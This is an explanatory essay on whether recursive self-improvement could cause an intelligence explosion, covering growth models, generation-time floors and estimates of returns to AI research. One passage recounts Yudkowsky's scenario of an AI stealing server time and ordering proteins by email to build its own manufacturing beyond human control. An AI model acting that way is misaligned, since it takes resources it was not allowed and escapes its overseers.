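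The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the idea that a mind can raise its own intelligence by working on itself. A passage from his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, describes the brain as one part of a larger system that includes the body, other people and culture. Chollet thinks our environment currently limits our intelligence more than our brains do, and that much of human intelligence is outside the brain, in civilisation. A better brain in the same surroundings might therefore achieve little more. According to Mind Matters (2018), he expects intelligence to keep increasing as civilisation and AI advance, but at a linear pace.

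In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with the help of technology. Human intelligence has changed little over a period in which people have learned to do much more.

Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a kind of superpower. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answered that this describes humans well from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that someone from 1517 might think the civilisation of 2017 had magic. He also pointed out that Go programs had recently become much better very quickly, without anything he would call self-improving AI.

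The comparison with 1517 supports Chollet at least as much as Yudkowsky. It shows that enormous differences in capability are possible, but people in 2017 had much the same brains as people in 1517, with five more centuries of accumulated knowledge. Chimpanzees are a better example for Yudkowsky, because a chimpanzee raised among engineers does not become an engineer. Differences between brains matter, even if a human brain also needs a culture to learn from.

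The Go programs are evidence that a machine can sometimes do without human culture. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and after about three days it beat an earlier superhuman version by 100 games to none. But the rules of Go fully describe the program's environment, and it can play millions of games entirely on a computer, while a system trying to discover a new drug has no complete set of rules to work from.

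*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quantifies the environment's role using simulations in which an agent makes discoveries by choosing hypotheses and testing them. More intelligent agents choose better. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is worth testing. A perfect agent always picks a good one. An agent that identifies the best hypothesis a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses picks a good one 19% of the time, so the perfect agent is about five times as fast. However rare good hypotheses become, the perfect agent is never more than ten times as fast as this one.

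A test takes the same time however intelligent the agent that chooses it. When Luuk made each test a hundred times as long, to represent physical experiments, even the perfect agent needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in a digital setting. This limit assumes that a more intelligent agent cannot invent quicker tests, though human scientists often do. Luuk also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields. Much of AI research is digital, so Chollet's objection probably applies less to an AI improving its own software than to one trying to transform medicine or manufacturing.

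### Thorstad: a strong claim with weak support

Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the growth that would have to follow. The versions of the argument he criticises require machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, at an accelerating rate. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. At 2% growth a year, it would take almost 350.

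The acceleration would also have to last. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, a model of this accelerating growth implied that population would become infinite by 2026. But growth slowed, and the projection Thorstad cites shows population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. A period of acceleration is therefore poor evidence that it will continue through many more doublings.

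He thinks such an unusual claim needs strong evidence, and gives four further reasons for doubt: good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, physical limits eventually slow growth, and improvements in hardware produce much smaller gains in intelligence. He argues that AI systems doing research would also face the first problem, because easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

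Thorstad's most distinctive point is about hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years, and Thorstad asks what notion of intelligence could make that true. He also cites a study that found exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

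However, whether an improvement is linear depends on how one measures it. In chess's Elo rating system, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against an unchanged opponent by about ten. A program that gained 400 points every few years would therefore improve linearly as measured by its rating, but exponentially as measured by its odds.

A self-improving system should be measured by how much useful research it can do. Doubling an AI's computing power might make it only slightly better at chess but twice as productive at research, because two copies can run separate experiments. Its chess rating would then understate the gain. But if most of the extra experiments turn out to be useless, Thorstad's pessimism is justified. Evidence from games and weather forecasts cannot show which outcome to expect.

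Another of Yudkowsky's replies to the argument from hardware is that chess programs had recently been improving much faster than their hardware, so extra computing power was not the only source of progress. An AI doing research would look for better algorithms as well as use more chips. That weakens the inference from slow returns on hardware, but better algorithms also become harder to find.

Thorstad's case is strongest against the most ambitious versions of the argument. He grants that diminishing returns may not do much to slow research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. An acceleration that compressed several years of AI progress into one might be a jump of that size, and someone who expects only such an acceleration has less to prove than Bostrom.

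### One system or the whole economy

Even if AI improves very quickly, one AI would not necessarily get far ahead of the others. In 2008 Hanson doubted that a firm like UberTool could outgrow the world by improving its own tools, and he has a similar view of AI. In Yudkowsky's summary of that view, which he warns Hanson has not confirmed, no single agent can contribute more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, even after machines reach the human level. For some time, an AI would gain more from the world's research than from its own.

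In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding develops the point with an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses computers to design its chips, and the better chips make those computers more powerful, which helps Intel design the next generation. Intel has therefore been a self-improving system for decades, with abilities no individual has. Yet its growth slowed as it got larger, as happens at most big technology companies.

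Vinding argues that programmers are only one component in this system. If a million times as many agents suddenly started to write software, hardware and energy would become the bottleneck, and removing it would require advancing the whole economy. Vinding adds that many engines and power plants already reach 15% to 40% of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so even agents with greater cognitive ability could not double that efficiency more than a couple of times.

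Yudkowsky replies that Intel's faster chips did not give its engineers faster brains, whereas an AI could reinvest its gains in its own intelligence. If it found a better algorithm, it could think better the same day. It could also buy or steal time on other people's servers. In his scenario, these quick gains make the AI capable enough to design new proteins. It orders them from laboratories by email and uses them to build its own advanced manufacturing equipment, after which it no longer needs the rest of the economy.

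The scenario requires software gains large enough to last until the AI can build its own equipment. If they run out sooner, the AI will have to buy chips and electricity like everyone else, and Vinding's analysis applies. If they last, the size of the world economy gives less protection than Hanson supposes. The Bun rewrite partly fits both views. One company's model did most of the work on a component of its own harness, but it used Rust, which a large community outside the company had built.

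Improvement spread over the whole economy could still be fast. Hanson has predicted that the economy could eventually take between a month and a year to double. An economy that doubled every month would grow about four-thousandfold in a year, which would be more dramatic than many people's idea of an intelligence explosion. Vinding is more sceptical, noting that economic growth slowed modestly during decades when computing power grew exponentially, but accepts that the world economy's growth rate has risen sharply in the past. So whether one AI pulls ahead is partly a separate question from how fast overall progress is.

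### A threshold or a gradual start

Good's paragraph suggests two periods. At first, people do all the AI research and progress is fairly predictable. Then they build a machine that surpasses them at everything, and progress suddenly becomes much faster. Planned Obsolescence finds this too all-or-nothing. A post from the time of GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, describes researchers already giving the model small coding jobs. Each generation of models could take on a little more of the work and help produce the next generation sooner. An explosion might then begin long before any one system could do all the research.

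Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has defended a similar view. He thinks *k* passes 1 well before anything dramatic happens, while progress is still slow by human standards. Models that write mediocre code speed up engineers slightly, and better models speed them up more. On this view, AI will become good at AI research at about the same time as it becomes good at other demanding work, and people will be able to use the trend to forecast much of what follows.

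According to LessWrong, progress could still become abrupt if one improvement leads directly to another, if researchers come across a run of unusually easy problems, or if there is a hardware overhang. An overhang exists when the world already has far more computing power than current software can use well, so a better program could exploit it immediately.

Nate Soares of MIRI, writing with Bensinger, defended the older argument in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022). They say its important conclusion was that a sufficiently intelligent AI would rapidly surpass humans by a wide margin, not that someone would build a "seed AI", a small, well-understood program that rewrites itself. They say MIRI stressed self-improvement because others at the time claimed that AI could not get far beyond people, or that growth would continue at its usual rate after it did. They still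 consider the argument correct.

They also concede that deep learning has shown people may "fumble their way" to very powerful AI without understanding intelligence, and that such an AI might do extraordinary things before it improves itself much. A commenter objected that the post rewrites history, since MIRI's predecessor, the Singularity Institute, had planned to build a seed AI. That objection is relevant to how well the early writers predicted the future, but it does not affect whether the argument is sound.

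When Christiano pressed Soares on the threshold, Soares replied that he expected sudden change mainly for reasons other than recursive self-improvement. He pointed to human evolution, in which natural selection slowly pushed our ancestors past some point that chimpanzees never reached, and a different, much faster process then drove progress. He suspected that he and Yudkowsky had sometimes confused the threshold for self-improvement with thresholds like the one in human evolution. So Soares could be right that AI will advance abruptly even if Christiano is right about how self-improvement begins.

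Research could also speed up gradually at first and then abruptly. Suppose AI does its share of research in almost no time while people do the rest at their usual pace. By Amdahl's law, research goes ten times as fast when AI does 90% of the work, but a hundred times as fast when it does 99%. If AI's share rises steadily, most of the acceleration comes at the end. Someone who saw a modest, predictable speed-up in the early years might badly underestimate the effect of automating the last few per cent.

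Events so far fit the account in which self-improvement begins gradually. AI systems write code and edit their own harnesses while people still direct the work, which Good's division into two periods would not suggest. Neither Christiano's argument nor a few years of experience shows how hard the last part of AI research will be to automate.

### Superintelligence without the loop

Good's argument makes superintelligence the result of machines designing machines, but there may be other ways to get there. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, consider how AI might go from the human level to a system more capable than large organisations of people. They describe four routes:

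- scaling, in which developers use more computing power and data with much the same methods;
- paradigm shifts, in which someone finds a fundamentally different kind of AI;
- collectives, in which many AI agents together achieve more than any of them could alone;
- recursive improvement.

Several of these could happen at once. The first alone could have a large effect if recent trends continued. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on it 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together, these multiply effective computing power, the combined result of more hardware and better algorithms, by about 11 a year, which they round down to ten. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply it by ten billion.

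They do not claim to know how that would affect AI's abilities. If each equal step in ability requires exponentially more computing power, as in Thorstad's examples, even this growth would bring only steady progress. If ability grows in proportion to computing power, it would grow exponentially. Recursive improvement could make growth faster than exponential. They regard sustained growth of that kind as a strong assumption, though, and expect frictions to eventually bend the curve into an S-shape. They say nobody knows when this would happen, since the automation of AI research has only just begun.

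Good's paragraph joins two separate claims, that AI will speed up its own development and that it will reach superintelligence. People could reach superintelligence by another route, such as scaling, even if each self-improvement brought a smaller gain than the last. AI could also speed up its own development for a while and level off before reaching superintelligence. An objection to the self-improvement loop is therefore not necessarily an objection to superintelligence, and a machine that surpassed every human would not by itself prove that an intelligence explosion had taken place.

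## When a loop of improvements speeds up, levels off or runs away

A self-improving AI may speed up, slow down or keep a steady pace, depending on how its rate of improvement changes as it becomes more capable. Many mathematical models of recursive self-improvement build on one equation:

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*^*m*

Here *A* measures the AI's capability, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall speed (unrelated to the *k* in Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor). The exponent *m* determines how much greater capability helps the AI to improve further. If *m* is 0, a better AI improves no faster than a worse one. If *m* is 1, an AI that is twice as capable gains capability twice as fast, and if *m* is 2, four times as fast.

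Some papers write *r* for this exponent, but *r* is also the usual symbol for returns to research, the number of times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The two quantities are related but not equal, so a separate letter for the exponent helps avoid confusion.

### Three kinds of growth

Suppose an AI takes a year to double its capability. The second doubling requires twice as large a gain, but the AI now improves 2^*m* times as fast. The second doubling therefore takes 2/2^*m* times as long as the first, and each later doubling takes the same multiple of the one before it.

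| *m* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 0.5 times | just under 2 years |

Ten doublings make the AI about a thousand times as capable. If *m* is 1, capability doubles every year and growth is exponential. If *m* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues call this "fizzling out", although the AI would still eventually pass any level of capability.

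If *m* is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so their total length is finite however many there are. With *m* at 2, the doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and never total more than 24 months. Under the equation, the AI passes every finite level of capability before the 24-month point, which mathematicians call a singularity.

An AI levels off completely only if we add something to the equation, such as a ceiling on capability. Suppose *m* is 1 and the ceiling is a thousand times the starting level. A standard model reduces the rate of improvement by the fraction of the ceiling that the AI has reached. At ten times its starting capability, the AI improves only 1% more slowly than it would without a ceiling. At five hundred times, it improves half as fast, and at a thousand times it stops. It is therefore hard to estimate the ceiling from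 the early part of the curve.

The exponent may also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help with some parts of building AI more than others, which would cause temporary "growth spurts". For example, if software already uses its chips at half the maximum efficiency, even a brilliant AI can only double that efficiency. Progress might speed up while several such gains are available and slow down once they are used up.

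### A model of research

To estimate *m* for AI, economists often start from a general model of research by Charles Jones. Many earlier models predicted that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialised countries contradicted this, and proposed a modified version. Its central equation is:

rate of progress = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

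*A* is now the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent *λ* (lambda) allows for duplication. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating.

The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If *β* is 1, that percentage halves each time technology doubles.

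With a fixed number of researchers, this is the earlier growth equation with *m* equal to 1 − *β*. As long as ideas get harder to find at all, *m* is below 1 and growth slows. One can see what it would take to prevent this by dividing both sides by *A*:

growth rate = *δ* × *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

The growth rate stays constant only if *L*^*λ* rises as fast as *A*^*β*. This happens when technology grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as the number of researchers. The ratio *λ*/*β* is the returns to research, *r*. If *r* is a half, for example, and the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, technology grows by about 1% a year. Long-run growth therefore depends on population growth, which economists usually treat as coming from outside the model.

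### When AI does the research

AI could change this result because better AI technology also provides more researchers. Suppose that AI systems can do all AI research as well as people can. The size of the workforce is then

*L* = *C* × *A*,

where *C* is the amount of compute and *A* is the AI's efficiency, or how much research it does per unit of compute. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives

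rate of progress = *δ* × (*C* × *A*)^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*) = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*).

If compute stays fixed, this is the growth equation again, with *m* equal to 1 + *λ* − *β*, so progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^*λ*. The doubling also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^*β*.

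Suppose *λ* is 0.8. If *β* is 0.4, then *m* is 1.4 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If *β* is 1.2, then *m* is 0.6 and each doubling takes 32% longer than the last. In both cases AI does all of the research and passes every gain on to its successor, but the loop speeds up only in the first.

*λ* is greater than *β* exactly when *r* is greater than 1, which is why so much of the debate is about estimating *r*. Knowing *r* is enough to tell whether progress will speed up, but not how sharply it will accelerate or how soon it will become dramatic. For example, *r* is 2 both when *λ* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.4 and when *λ* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.2. But each doubling takes 76% as long as the last in the first case and 87% as long in the second.

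The calculation also assumes that AI does all the research. If some tasks still need people, the condition for acceleration is harder to meet.

### A labour explosion

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, August 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that the model above doesn't describe an intelligence explosion. *A* measures efficiency, so the number of AI systems grows but they don't become more intelligent. Ord calls this a "labour explosion".

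He still treats the model as roughly a lower bound on what could happen, because at every point the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. The fastest route would presumably involve both kinds of improvement.

However, the model may overstate what extra labour can do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that in models of this type, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. The standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

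A low *λ* does not solve this problem. It makes each extra student less useful, but doubling their number still multiplies progress by the same factor each time, so a large enough crowd can always overtake Radford. If some ideas are beyond the students no matter how many there are, a million copies of a mediocre AI might get stuck in the same way. Ord's lower bound would then be too high.

To apply the model to gains in capability, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable. If, as the same objection holds, one excellent researcher can do what no crowd of mediocre ones can, a more capable AI might contribute far more than this assumption allows. The model could therefore overestimate the effect of making AI cheaper and underestimate the effect of making it more intelligent.

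### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the growth equation, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is a consequence of using a power of *A*, and need not hold for other equations. His main example is

rate of improvement = *k* × *A* × log *A*.

If we use logarithms to base 2, log *A* is the number of times capability has doubled since *A* was 1. The growth rate is proportional to this number, so it keeps rising. Suppose an AI has doubled once and takes another year to double again. Under this equation, the total number of doublings itself doubles every year:

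- after one year, the AI has doubled twice and is 4 times as capable as when *A* was 1;
- after two years, it has doubled four times and is 16 times as capable;
- after three years, it has doubled eight times and is 256 times as capable;
- after four years, it has doubled sixteen times and is 65,536 times as capable.

This eventually overtakes any exponential, but capability is still finite on every date, however far ahead one looks.

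Ord suggests that the equation might apply if *A* is the number of automated researchers and the productivity of each rises slowly as their number grows, in proportion to log *A*. Multiplying the number of researchers by the productivity of each gives *A* × log *A*. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred this equation to those that reach infinity, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

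The range between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow in equations of this kind. Replacing log *A* with its square produces a singularity, while a little extra duplication of work could make growth slower than exponential. Ord says he would regard this intermediate case as little more than an interesting footnote if improvement were continuous.

### Generation time

The equations so far assume that an AI benefits from each improvement immediately. In practice, it has to complete a round of work first, such as designing and training its successor. The time each round takes is called the generation time.

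Ord compares this to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are so short that a continuous equation works well enough. A round of AI development may last months, and steps that long would make a large difference.

Suppose *m* is 2, *k* is 1 and an AI starts with a capability of 1. If it improves continuously, its capability reaches infinity after one year. If it can improve only once a year, by adding the square of its current capability, its capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This is still very fast, and each generation brings a larger percentage gain than the last. But capability remains finite, because there have been only five generations and each has added a finite amount.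 If the generation time is fixed, no rule for the size of the gains can produce a singularity.

A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve dividing a journey into infinitely many steps. Generations of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, each half as long as the last, meet the condition because they add up to 24 months. If the *n*th generation instead takes 12/*n* months, giving 12, 6, 4, 3 and so on, the condition isn't met, because the total length grows without limit even though the generation time still shrinks towards zero.

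Capability must also grow without limit over the generations, though the gains can be small. If each generation adds one unit of capability and takes half as long as the last, capability goes to infinity after 24 months. Both conditions are necessary, so an AI whose generation times shrink too slowly never reaches a singularity, however much larger each gain is than the last.

Solomonoff's speed explosion satisfies both conditions, and all its doublings together take four years. Each generation is shorter than the last because his AI designers keep making computers faster. Gains in intelligence would produce a singularity only if they also shortened the generations.

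Once we account for generation time, strong feedback normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. Such growth no longer requires an unusual equation like *A* × log *A*.

Generation time is different from doubling time. In the example of yearly improvement, every generation takes a year, but capability doubles in the first year and rises about 1,800-fold in the fifth, so the average doubling time falls from a year to about five weeks. A shrinking doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but growth can run away to infinity only if the generation time shrinks too.

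### A floor on generation time

Suppose that each generation of AI is 1.5 times as capable as the last. The first takes 12 months to produce, and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The total time for infinitely many generations is

12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months.

Without a floor on generation time, capability therefore goes to infinity as month 40 approaches.

Now suppose that no generation can take less than a month. The first seven take 12, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1, 2.9, 2.0 and 1.4 months, a total of about 37 months. By then, the AI is about 17 (1.5⁷) times as capable as at the start. Without the limit, the eighth generation would take slightly less than a month, so it and every later generation take exactly a month. From then on, capability grows by half every month, which is exponential growth.

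The outcome depends heavily on the height of the floor:

| Shortest possible generation | Generations before the floor applies | Time taken | Capability by then | Growth per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 30 months | 5 times | 5-fold |
| 1 month | 7 | 37 months | 17 times | 130-fold |
| 1 week | 12 | 39 months | 130 times | over a billionfold |

All three floors rule out a singularity, but they allow very different rates of growth. A fivefold gain each year would resemble rapid technological progress, while a billionfold gain each year would almost certainly hit some other limit within months.

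Growth returns to exponential only if each generation improves on the last by the same multiple. If each generation added a fixed amount, growth would become linear once the floor applied. If the multiple kept rising, growth would stay faster than exponential, as in the example of yearly improvement.

Ord thinks there is very likely some limit to how short a loop of improvement can get. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, while improving the main training process takes months and rewriting a harness can take seconds. AI could shorten many of these loops a great deal, but each probably has some minimum length.

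The shortest loops also change the smallest part of the system. Ord considers a fixed model that repeatedly redesigns its own harness. He thinks it might make some improvements but is very unlikely to take off unless the model changes too. This matters for recursive task optimisation, which relies heavily on editing a harness. Quick rounds produce a singularity only if capability keeps growing without limit, and Ord expects the gains to run out. To keep improving, the system would probably also have to change its weights, which means waiting for long training runs again.

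Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion might pass through several phases. At first, people do the research and growth is exponential at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, each generation takes less time than the last and growth is faster than exponential. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

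The level at which self-improvement stops might be far below the greatest possible intelligence. An AI could reach the limits of silicon chips or neural networks before it found anything better. It could also lack training data about subjects that people rarely write down. Two intelligence explosions that started from different kinds of AI might therefore end at different levels.

Wiblin, who interviewed Ord in July 2026, reports that Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. The argument for a floor gives that conclusion only limited support, because in the example with a one-month floor, AI still becomes 130 times as capable in the following year, even though there is no singularity.

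### What a singularity predicts

A singularity in an equation gives a date by which the equation must have stopped describing the world, not a prediction that anything infinite will happen. In the example with a one-month floor, nothing special happens in month 40. The AI completes its tenth generation shortly before then, at about 58 times its original capability, and goes on to the eleventh.

The equation could still be useful before that date. Ord notes that such a model might fit for only a short time but over a very large range of capabilities. If it predicts the rise better than an equally simple exponential and explains why the pace is increasing, it is a successful model even though it eventually fails.

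Chan and colleagues also caution that economists have tested models like Jones's against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than in an intelligence explosion. The models may not work for enormous numbers of researchers, because people or machines have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast.

A real quantity can go to infinity without anything strange happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time a machine runs between failures. If an AI makes fewer and fewer mistakes on a kind of task and finally makes none, this measure becomes infinite, but the AI's success rate has only risen to 100%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a similar measure called the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks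 like those in METR's tests. The AI might still be uncreative or slow to learn, and another AI might solve much harder problems.

For many pairs of capability measures, the choice between them doesn't affect whether there is a singularity. If capability goes to infinity on one scale, its logarithm does too. But the choice does affect whether growth looks exponential. For example, a steady rise in a player's chess rating corresponds to exponential growth in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

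Even with a good scale, a few years of measurements cannot settle whether growth will run away without strong assumptions about the equation, because the outcome depends on every later generation. If an AI's capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth is faster than exponential. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, capability never reaches infinity. In the generation example, an observer would see the same progress with or without the one-month floor until after month 37.

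Ord therefore recommends looking at how quickly generation times are falling and how much further they could fall, as well as at capability growth. He suggests governments might require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main training run and the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.

A one-time speedup in research could be dangerous even if the curve of progress kept the same shape. If AI made research ten times as fast and then never sped it up again, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

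## Diminishing returns: whether improvements get harder faster than AI gets better

Improvements to AI tend to get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, so each takes more research than the one before. Tadepalli counts among the easy gains already used up removing duplicates from the web text used to train language models and finding a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

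Diminishing returns are the main objection to premise 3, that each improvement makes further improvement easier. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) accept that improvements get harder to find but still think an explosion is plausible, because an AI that gets better at research can cope with harder problems.

### How much harder ideas have become elsewhere

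Economists have studied the same effect in older industries. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, as evidence that fields from agriculture to semiconductors needed ever more research to maintain a steady rate of progress. In the Jones model, this means *β* is above 0.

A field can need more research for each improvement and still have very high returns. Eth and Davidson report an earlier estimate that *r*, the returns to research, has been about 7 for computer hardware, and was about 5 for the graphics chips used for AI between 2006 and 2022. If *r* is 5, the cost of computing halves five times whenever total research spending doubles, and each halving takes about 15% more research than the last. These figures may be too high, because chip factories also cut their costs through practice and larger scale.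 But the true value of *r* would be below 1 only if the estimates were several times too high.

Returns look much lower for the economy as a whole. Research effort has grown faster than output per person for many decades, which implies an *r* below 1 if research drives most of that growth. Ideas seem to get harder to find almost everywhere, but at such different rates that we can't infer *r* for AI from chips or the wider economy.

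### How much difference *r* makes

A more efficient AI adds to the AI research workforce, so progress can speed up even though ideas get harder to find, provided *r* is above 1. Agriculture lacks this feedback because a better tractor can't do agricultural research.

Suppose that AI does all the research, hardware stays fixed and AI systems never duplicate each other's work. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI systems are available to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long as the last.

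If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last, but the research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 89% as long. If *r* is 0.83, each doubling takes 2.3 times as much research and 15% longer. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 34 months | 96 months | about 18,000 years |
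| 0.83 | 13.8 months | 15.9 months | 21 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 7.3 months | 4.4 months | 2.5 years |

Every value of *r* in the table except 1 comes from the published estimates below. The difference between 0.83 and 1.2 is hard to see at first and becomes obvious only over many doublings. The first three doublings take 42 months at 0.83 and 32 months at 1.2, and an error of a few months in measuring each doubling could hide that gap.

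Duplicated work would make the two cases even more alike. If doubling the number of AI systems made progress only 1.4 times as fast, the second doubling at *r* = 1.2 would take 11.3 months instead of 10.7.

Progress can be fast in absolute terms even when *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which *r* is 0.7 and automation has already cut the first doubling to one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. They think this is roughly as fast as the leading AI systems were improving in early 2025 from better software and more hardware together. The objection from diminishing returns would be correct in this case, since each doubling takes longer than the last, but AI that could already do all AI research would still make about a year's progress at the 2025 rate without new hardware.

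### How researchers estimate *r*

No AI system yet does all of its own research, so estimates of *r* rely mostly on the record of human researchers. The basic calculation divides one growth rate by another:

*r* = growth rate of AI efficiency / growth rate of research input.

Efficiency here means how little computing an AI needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings. He measures research input by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which grow about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives an *r* of 1.07.

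The definition of *r* uses all the research ever done, but this calculation uses the current size of the workforce. If the workforce has grown at a steady rate for long enough, total research grows at the same rate. If hiring has only recently sped up, total research grows more slowly than the workforce, and the calculation underestimates *r*.

Several groups have made estimates of this kind. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, among other fields, in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used data on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Ho and Whitfill give separate figures for computer vision and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The table follows a comparison by Tadepalli, who calculated the range for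 chess from the standard error that Erdil and colleagues reported.

| Source | Method | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Average of four efficiency measures, divided by staff growth | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
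| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, with allowances for gains the data miss | – | 1–4 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above it. The estimates are also less independent than they look, because computer vision contributes to four of the six rows. Tadepalli's estimate dates from late October 2026. When he varied his inputs at random within their plausible ranges, *r* was above 1 in 56% of cases. The evidence slightly favours acceleration but is compatible with a fizzle.

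### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of field. Eth and Davidson also list results from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. These are 1.1 for linear programming, a method of planning the best use of limited resources, and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Such programs don't normally use deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI models, and the chess programs in the study didn't either. The chess result is therefore weak evidence that AI research will slow down, and the 3.5 is equally weak evidence that it will lead to an intelligence explosion. Language models are the closest match to the systems that would do the research.

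Even within AI, people measure efficiency in very different ways. Tadepalli combined four measures, giving half the weight to the first in the table below and a sixth to each of the others. The last column shows each measure divided by his estimate of staff growth.

| What the measure covers | Efficiency growth per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Running a language model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
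| Training a language model to a fixed level of performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training an image-recognition system to a fixed level of performance | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that help equally at every scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The computing needed to run a model matters most for the feedback loop, because it determines how many AI researchers can run on a given set of chips. But the estimate of it relies on the prices of a small number of freely downloadable models between April 2024 and November 2025. The estimates for training cover about a decade and measure computing directly, but they don't cover the computing needed to run a model once it is trained.

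The last row is so much lower because many improvements work better the more computing power a developer uses. Researchers produced that figure by retraining older types of language model with and without particular innovations. They could explain an almost 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Dividing the whole gain by this factor leaves only a 2.6-fold gain that small and large systems share.

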